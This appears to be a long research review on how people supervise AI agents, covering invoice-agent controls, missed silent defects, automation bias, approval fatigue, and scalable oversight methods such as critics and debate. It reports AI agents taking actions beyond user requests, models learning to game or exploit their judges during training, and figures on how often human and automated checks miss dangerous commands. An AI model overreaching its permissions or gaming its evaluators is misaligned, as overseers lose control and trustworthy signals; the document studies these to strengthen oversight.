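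The goal needs to be more specific than "process the invoices", which does not settle which document to follow when the invoice and the order disagree, or what counts as a duplicate. One developer in Park's study writes down the situation, the success criteria and the things to watch out for. Developers in online discussions that the researchers also studied list what an agent must leave alone. One of them uses a "change contract", which covers the files the agent may alter, the behaviour expected and what it must not touch. For the invoices, the contract might put last quarter's entries off limits.

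*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of tests of AI skill, lists several behaviours needed to supervise an agent, including choosing the smallest set of permissions that the task needs. This agent can read invoices, orders and contracts and write draft entries in a separate ledger, but it has no access to payments or suppliers' bank details. Removing the access is safer than telling the agent not to use it, since agents often misread instructions.

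Before the agent starts, the manager should also decide what evidence, beyond the agent's own statement, will show that it has finished. The numbers of invoices entered, rejected and skipped should add up to 10,000, their total value should match the scanning system's total, and each entry should link to its source document. The agent should also list every check that failed or did not run.

The stopping conditions come next. The agent might have to stop and ask about any invoice over £50,000, or any that gives new bank details for a known supplier. It might also have to stop if more than 3% of a batch fails to match, because that could mean the plan itself is wrong, for example if a large supplier has changed the layout of its invoices. Carrying on could produce hundreds of wrong entries before anyone looked.

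To review the result, the manager can check a random sample. If a share p of the invoices is wrong, each invoice drawn has a probability of 1 − p of being right, and the probability that a sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 of 10,000 invoices (1%) are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one error, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. A manager who checks 100 invoices therefore has more than a one in three chance of drawing a sample with no errors.

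If the manager checks 300 invoices and finds no errors, she can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 1%. To be equally confident that no more than 10 of the 10,000 invoices were wrong, she would have to check about 2,600 and find no errors.

These calculations assume that the manager recognises every error in the sample. A manager who misses half of them has only a 78% chance of finding an error among 300 invoices, and would need to check about 600 to get back to 95%. Random sampling is also no more likely to pick large invoices than small ones. If ten invoices make up most of the money, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of them, so the manager should check all ten and sample the rest.

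Finally, the manager may need to recover from a mistake. Suppose the 300 invoices contain three errors, all credit notes that the agent entered as bills. Correcting only those three would leave perhaps 97 others, so the manager has to find every credit note in the batch. Verí's list includes keeping a copy of the last good state and choosing between continuing, narrowing the task, going back, restarting and escalating. Restarting from the clean copy is safest if the wrong entries have already affected suppliers' balances or the agent's later decisions. The manager should then draw a new sample, since the old one can't reveal errors introduced by the correction, and add a rule on credit notes to the agent's standing instructions.

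Most of this is ordinary office control, but someone has to know that credit notes exist and that agents may mistake them for bills.

### Asking the wrong way

Reviewing the work carefully may not help much if the person left out an important fact at the start. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants said what they would do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

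When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. People without these chatbots did no worse at choosing the course of action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

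The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the information needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. Both problems are failures of description in Dakan and Feller's terms.

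In the same study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. The drop from 95% to 69% came from incomplete descriptions and the models' misreadings. The larger drop, from 69% to below 35%, happened because people did not include the right suggestion in their final answer. Picking it out was not easy, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

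The participants acted out a written case, and real patients might describe their own pain better or worse. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask more follow-up questions. The system would then do some of the directing that otherwise takes skill from the user, as it did in the redesigned diagnosis trial, where clinicians only had to paste in the case.

Tests without real people were poor predictors of how well people did with the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions on the same topics as their scenarios, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using those models. When another language model played the participants, it did better than real people, and its results only weakly predicted theirs. Simulations may improve with better data. *ChatBench* (2025) reports that training a simulated user on records of real people working with AI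 raised the correlation between its estimates and real results by more than 20 points on new questions.

### Self-ratings and tests

Asking people to rate their own AI skills doesn't seem to identify who is good with AI, though it is the simplest method. Verí combined three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The correlation was r = .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

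To see how weak this is, suppose an employer picks someone from the top half of the self-ratings. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that this person is also in the top half on the test is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of r = .055 gives 52%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The upper end of the interval gives only 55%.

The evidence is narrow, however. All three studies come from one research programme, tested German-speaking adults and used versions of the same questionnaire. One study accounts for 77% of the weight, and its reported p-value does not match its correlation and sample size. Without it, the estimate rises to .107, but two studies are too few for a precise estimate. When Verí added a study of 288 teachers, which compared parts of the scores instead of the totals, the estimate was .079. The relationship looks weak in each analysis,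 though it could differ with other questionnaires or in other professions.

The weak correlation seems to come from the self-ratings, not from a bad test. In one of the three studies, test scores correlated .58 with another knowledge test and only .04 with the self-ratings. People seem to be reporting their confidence rather than their ability, as METR's developers were when they believed AI had made them faster. This matters because Caplin, Li and colleagues found that workers with accurate beliefs about their own ability make better use of AI.

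Questionnaires can do better when they ask about habits. Verí describes a 13-item scale on whether people verify AI outputs, want to understand them and reflect on their use. In a fact-checking task with a chatbot, people with higher scores checked claims in more ways and judged them more accurately. Asking people what they intend to do has its own limits. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati showed 56 students, mostly of computer science, an AI's answers to questions about short videos. Asked how they would handle a similar task in future, the students said in 58.7% of cases that they would use the AI and check its output, but they never had to do the checking. The researchers propose recording what people hand over, what they inspect and when they take back control, but they have not yet tried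 this.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks at behaviour. The company used Dakan and Feller's framework to define 24 behaviours, then had its models look for the 11 that are visible in conversations, using a sample of 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and give examples (by 13.4 points), but less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 points) or check facts (by 3.7 points). Finished-looking work may discourage questions, though Anthropic notes that users may have tested the program or checked the document elsewhere.

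The 13 behaviours that the index does not measure include being honest about AI's part in the work and considering the consequences of sharing it, so it provides almost no information about diligence. It also records whether a behaviour occurred, but not whether it helped. A user who challenges a correct answer and talks Claude out of it would score as more fluent, even though this raises f in the override inequality. Anthropic found that conversations in which users refined the work showed about twice as many of the other behaviours, but users have more chances to show any behaviour in longer conversations.

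The gap is widest for supervising agents. Verí rated what 20 tests and questionnaires cover, and 17 had nothing on operating an agent. The other three covered only part of it. One had a single question about customising an agent, one measured whole teams in a game, and one was a realistic exercise for US Navy robotics training. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers the full set of skills in the invoice example, including permissions, replanning, independent review and recovery. The review did not search every database and had only one rater, so it may have missed or misjudged some tests.

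Verí proposes combining a knowledge test, a verification task and a measure of how people rely on AI with a practical exercise based on the person's job. One exercise changes a fact partway through and records what the person does about the agent's plan and permissions. Candidates would have to pass every part, so a high knowledge score could not make up for giving an agent write access when it only needed to read. Nobody has tested the whole set yet. There is some reason to expect that the practical part would be useful, because the Navy exercise revealed more about applied skill than general tests did.

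PISA, the OECD's international study of school pupils, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). EU law already requires some AI training, but the European policy institute interface argues that general AI literacy frameworks are not sufficient for workplaces.

### Is working with AI a separate ability?

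If people who are good at a job are also good at doing it with AI, there is little need for a separate test of the second ability. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tried to separate the two abilities in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using data on 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form,

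ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

where P is the probability of a correct answer. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance, and someone one unit above it has about 73%. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. This allows for difficulty, so that a person who happened to get easier questions with AI doesn't look like a better collaborator.

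*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that adding a second ability improved expected predictive accuracy by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2. If one ability were enough to explain the results, the gain should have been small. This shows that θ and κ are not identical, but they could still be closely related. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with high ability did best overall with AI, while those with lower ability gained most from it.

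Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and how they see things, predicted κ but not θ. When working with AI, this might mean noticing that the system has not been told something. Failing to notice would fit Bean's conversations, in which people left out symptoms they had just read about, but Bean and colleagues did not measure theory of mind.

Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 23. They call this synergy, but they compare it with people working alone, so it is augmentation as defined earlier. *Claims of emergence* argues that collaboration produces new information, because people with AI improved on questions that neither the person nor the AI could solve alone. It also reports that people with no measured theory of mind gained nothing from AI, but the interval around that estimate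 (−0.07, from −0.84 to 0.70) is too wide to rule out a sizeable gain or loss. The paper draws on Riedl and Weidmann's study and does not test new participants, so it is not a replication.

### New skills or ordinary management?

The best evidence that these are old skills comes from an experiment on leadership. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people lead six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents. Each team had to solve puzzles, such as why a machine had failed, and every member held different clues. The leader had to draw out the clues by asking questions and then estimate how likely each answer was.

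People who led AI agents well also tended to lead humans well. The correlation was .67, or .81 after correcting for measurement error, and it was still .69 when the researchers also controlled for puzzle-solving skill, general intelligence and typing speed. With both kinds of team, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but did not write more words. People who were more willing to lead AI agents tended to be more overconfident, so asking for volunteers may be a poor way to choose an agent's supervisor.

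This does not show that a good manager can supervise the invoice agent. Weidmann and colleagues built their agents to stand in for human teammates, and the leaders had to get information out of them, but did not have to set permissions, find silent defects or undo a bad run. Emotion also mattered less with the agents. A positive tone was associated with better results in human teams but not in AI teams.

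The invoice procedure supports the view that little about these skills is new. Companies limited who could sign cheques, checked samples and kept backups long before AI. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy compared supervisory control to managing staff, and most of Park's seven stages have a counterpart in Sheridan's five. Much of the remaining skill is subject knowledge, since the person who catches a defect is often the one who knows the field.

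Differences between AI agents and employees could still mislead an experienced manager. A junior accountant who can build a complicated forecast can usually be trusted to read the instructions, but the agents in the finance test failed mostly because they misread instructions and used poor judgement. An agent can also repeat the same mistake across thousands of invoices and describe the result fluently, where a confused employee may hesitate or ask a colleague. Managers normally learn whom to trust over months of working together, but a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

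Most of what the frameworks describe looks like management and subject knowledge, applied to AI systems with unfamiliar weaknesses. Knowledge of those weaknesses is the newest part, and it will go out of date fastest. Riedl and Weidmann's result suggests that there may also be a separate ability to work with AI, but their participants answered reasoning questions in conversation, which is very different from supervising agents. To show that supervising agents is a distinct skill, researchers would have to find that a test of AI skill improves predictions of who supervises agents well, even after accounting for management ability and subject knowledge. An employer who needs to choose a supervisor now could give candidates a batch of invoices with known errors and see which errors they find.

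## Why do people miss errors when they supervise AI?

Planting known errors in an AI system's work can also show where a supervisor's checking goes wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this with a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* and recorded how 36 programmers checked its work. The programmers missed most of the errors that the automatic checks didn't reveal, and were usually confident that the code was right.

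### The silent-defect study

Each participant did six short Python tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or totalling members' charges. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

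The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, so it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The billing code, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

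Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the defect in 9 of 12 attempts at the billing task, but in only 1 of 12 attempts at a task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Average confidence was high on both tasks, at 4.5 out of 5 for billing and 4.1 for the other.

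| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific fault, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested for any particular fault. Many of them instead reran the code or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for.

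Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes probably went on repairing the code, so the gap overstates the extra time they spent checking. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Participants who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits the suspicion that much of the skill of supervising AI is knowing the subject.

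After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but they were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of one. The improvement could be due to the feedback or to practice, since every participant got both.

The researchers had expected a visible failure to make people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came in the task right after the failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). A test that allowed for people contributing more than one task gave p = .046, and the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

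This is weak evidence that the effect of a failure wears off quickly. The 9% comes from six people, and even if their 11 results were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%. The drop is also larger than the explanation predicts. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects before the visible failure and 40% of those after it (37% by the counts above). If a failure made people careful for one task and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell far below that. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

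### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to overlook problems that a system doesn't flag and to act on its wrong advice. The programmers who took a passed check as proof made the first of these mistakes.

One explanation is that checking competes for attention with everything else people are doing. Parasuraman and Manzey argued this in a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review, which found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load. Effort also matters. In an experiment described in the safety report, 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when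 a correction took extra work.

But people don't accept wrong advice indiscriminately. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

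In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw support in at least one source kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Supporting sources were usually a good sign. The AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But relying on this sign misled some doctors when the AI was wrong. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, though, so a plausible answer may also have made its sources look more supportive.

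AI advice can do more harm than good even among experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on 560 AI-aided assessments of whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. The experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

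Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In an experiment in *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either order. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier research in which people anchored more on AI when they had less time to decide. Anchoring is a particular problem with agents because the supervisor normally sees the finished work before forming any view of what it should contain.

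### Repeated success and approval fatigue

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people get worse at detecting a rare signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Improving an AI system can therefore make its remaining errors harder for a supervisor to notice. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking a system's work at first and then letting it run "Once I know it is doing a good job".

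A related problem is approval fatigue, where people who have to approve many actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably safe. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers let more than four in five through even early in a session.

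Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, they stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only slightly, from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%.

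Developers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 107 of them answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

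The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

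Shorter sessions and plainer requests may help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and took about 142 seconds to review the day's 18 actions. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, though the people and tasks were different.

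Yan had another group set rules in advance for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask", which left them to decide later, and they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. The rules also didn't reliably save time once setup time was included.

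### Losing track of the agent

A supervisor can pay close attention and still not know what an agent did. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 63% sometimes doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee said the instructions given to sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, were practically invisible. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared coding agents with simpler assistants and found that agents reduced users' effort, but users still had trouble understanding the agents' behaviour.

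Following the work also takes effort that people may not expect. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with reading code increased programmers' workload at every level of experience. The proposed explanation is that they still had to understand the code, and now also had to compare the AI's account with their own understanding.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they deal with these problems. They found four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, plan the task with it, watch it run and review the result.

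The developers put a lot of effort into planning, partly to make review easier. They split tasks into small pieces and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves. They rarely watched the agent run. They discussed review the most and found it difficult because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time trying to change a font size. When they asked the agent for a correction, they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts of the program.

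To cope, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, sometimes after a second agent had agreed with it.

The first shortcut fits Anthropic's figures, in which users examined plans more closely than individual commands. A plan is shorter and easier to judge, but the agent may not follow it. The second shortcut failed in the silent-defect study. The last shortcut is risky because a person who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether the second agent has made the same mistake.

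People would still have to judge the tests of AI-written code even if, as one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, good enough tests made it unnecessary to look at the code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a result breaks a stated condition. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing, and were equally confident about both. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

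Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that work too fast for anyone to follow completely, not as laziness. Their evidence is limited, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. In the later survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during a task, so watching agents work may have become more common.

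### What helps during a review

If the AI's answer acts as an anchor, people could commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier trials in which such methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three of these methods failed in a trial in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

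Answering before consulting the AI also had discouraging results in the medical trials. The doctors in Chanda's study answered first, but they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the AI. In the redesigned diagnosis trial, clinicians who formed their own view first did no better than those who consulted the AI first. Answering first also takes as long as doing the task. That may be acceptable for a diagnosis, but it defeats the purpose of giving an agent a week's work. A supervisor could instead write down a few expected results, such as how many credit notes the month's invoices should contain, though none of these trials tested that.

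Tests aimed at likely failures look more promising. In the silent-defect study, participants who tested for a specific fault went on to fix the defect in 26 of 40 tasks, while general checks almost never led to a fix. But the study wasn't a trial of a remedy, and the better programmers may have been more likely to think of the right test. AI can help write such tests. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who used generated tests to evaluate AI code reported a lower mental load. Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that people should check those tests carefully and ideally choose for themselves which failures to look for.

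Questions that make people reflect can also help, but the choice of question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to complete writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load, although participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. Combining the two may not have helped, and may even have done harm.

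*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that identifies the document that settles an accounting question could make checking easy enough, but a long account of the agent's reasoning probably wouldn't.

Even a short remedy takes a lot of time when people have to repeat it. Two minutes of reflection on each of 50 outputs a day adds up to an hour and forty minutes, and people could start clicking through the questions without reflecting.

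### Is light checking rational?

Some of the people who check lightly do so on purpose. A participant in the silent-defect study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not deserve more effort. This is reasonable up to a point. A more careful check is worth its cost when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains a silent defect, r is the extra share of defects that the careful check would catch, L is the average loss from a defect and c is the cost of the check. Suppose the check takes five extra minutes of a person's time, worth £5, and catches half of the defects that would otherwise get through. If 1 output in 100 has a defect, the check pays for itself only when the average defect costs more than £1,000. That rules it out for a rough prototype, but not for a large payment.

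People seem to check AI more carefully when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Participants in laboratory studies may therefore miss more errors than they would at work, where the stakes are usually higher.

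But this doesn't explain why, in 79% of the misses, the participants were confident that the code met the requirements. Someone who knowingly makes a quick check should be unsure of the result, so at least some of them seem to have believed they had checked enough.

The error rate, p, is also hard to know because people estimate it from the errors they notice. If 10% of an agent's outputs have silent defects and the supervisor catches 39% of those, the error rate will appear to be about 4%. The supervisor may then check less, catch fewer errors and conclude that the agent has improved.

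Light checking can also be rational on average but occasionally go badly wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that pays for all the harm its errors cause. As its automated checker improves, the organisation has less reason to invest in people's ability to find errors. In an invented example, 0.7% of errors get through while the checker works, but 78.5% get through when it first stops working. The organisation's expected costs are still lower with the better checker. However, if customers or patients bear part of the harm, the organisation will count too little of it and check less than it should.

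Light checking is easiest to justify when errors do little harm, are easy to reverse and are likely to become obvious on their own. In other cases, a supervisor can justify it only with a reliable estimate of the error rate. Getting that estimate requires thoroughly checking a random sample from time to time, even when everything looks fine.

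## How can people check work they could not do themselves?

The programmers who missed silent defects were judging short programs of a kind many of them could have written. AI systems now also produce work that is too long or too difficult for their supervisors to do, and supervisors cannot check such work just by paying closer attention.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. A person looking for two numbers that multiply to 8,633 would need 24 divisions if they tried the prime numbers in order. If an AI system answers "89 and 97", the person can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how the system found the numbers.

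This advantage shrinks when the claim is that something is absent, such as bugs in a billing program. One wrong total would prove there is a bug, but the program could get a total right and still have one. Long outputs are also hard to check because a mistake could be anywhere. Open-ended questions, such as whether to trust a new supplier, have no check equivalent to the multiplication.

Checking gets harder still when developers train an AI system on its judge's approval. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system is right half the time. About 90% of the accepted answers are then right. But training also rewards the wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the system may learn to produce more of them, which researchers call judge hacking. If the judge comes to accept 60% of wrong answers, only about 61% of the accepted answers are right. The approval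 rate has risen from 52.5% to 77.5%, which looks like progress, but the system is still right only half the time.

Scalable oversight is a set of methods for supervising AI work that people can't judge unaided. The main proposals are to split the work into parts that people can check, have AI critics look for faults, and have AI systems debate each other.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

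An overseer or an AI system can split a task by dividing a claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and continuing until a person can judge each one. The verdict on the original claim is then based on those judgements.

Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on a proof of the prime number theorem, the theorem about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The project had a "blueprint" showing every statement in the proof and which statements depended on which. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could each take on one small goal.

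In other fields, some of the parts may also require judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate any assessment that cites the experiment. The paper argues that splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but leaves open how far this holds for safety research.

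Even judging each part well may not be enough when there are many parts. If a person judges each of 20 parts correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is only about 36% (0.95²⁰). If one misjudged part makes the verdict wrong, someone who could judge the whole claim correctly 60% of the time would do better not to split it. Somebody also has to check that the original claim follows from the parts.

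### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in a piece of work, so the person only has to decide whether each reported fault is real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

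Anthropic tested how well its models find bugs that break a rule the software should follow. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code of four software projects as it was before 21 known bugs were fixed. To get credit for a bug, the model had to find an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. It found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule the code had to obey.

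This suggests that a person can help a critic without being able to find the bug. Someone who knows that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out can tell the critic, then check any failing example it finds. But the researchers knew which rule each bug broke. An overseer usually wouldn't know which of a program's many rules to mention, so the 20 is probably optimistic.

Newer models did much better at reviewing code without being told the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models may have memorised some of the bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised in a separate memory test. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt and needed only one to succeed, so the scores don't measure how many false alarms a person would have to sort through.

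### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Exposing the other side's mistakes helps each debater win, which may help the judge notice errors they would have missed alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people to test this. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three short turns each, and the judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

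The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, the judge could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Accuracy there fell from about 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Debate clearly changed some mistaken minds, but 57.6% is not a high score when guessing between two answers would get 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too few to show that they did better than guessing after the debate. The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief. A weighted vote among several judges did better; its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

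People can't judge every answer in training, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge some of them. Results with these weaker judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 that used debate to train models. In one, the debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less reward gaming than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

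Consultancy, in which one system gives a person an answer and its reasons, is closer to how most people use AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites research in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. The study design partly explains this, because a judge who always agrees with an adviser that is wrong half the time will be right only half the time. An ordinary AI system may be right far more often, but the finding shows that a more capable system can also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

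*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems cooperate instead of competing, by narrowing their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. If two agents disagreed about the law firm's ledgers, for example, they might trace the disagreement to whether the firm could recover the contract attorneys' fees. The accountant could then open the document that settles this. The method only works when the systems disagree, so it can't catch a mistake that both make.

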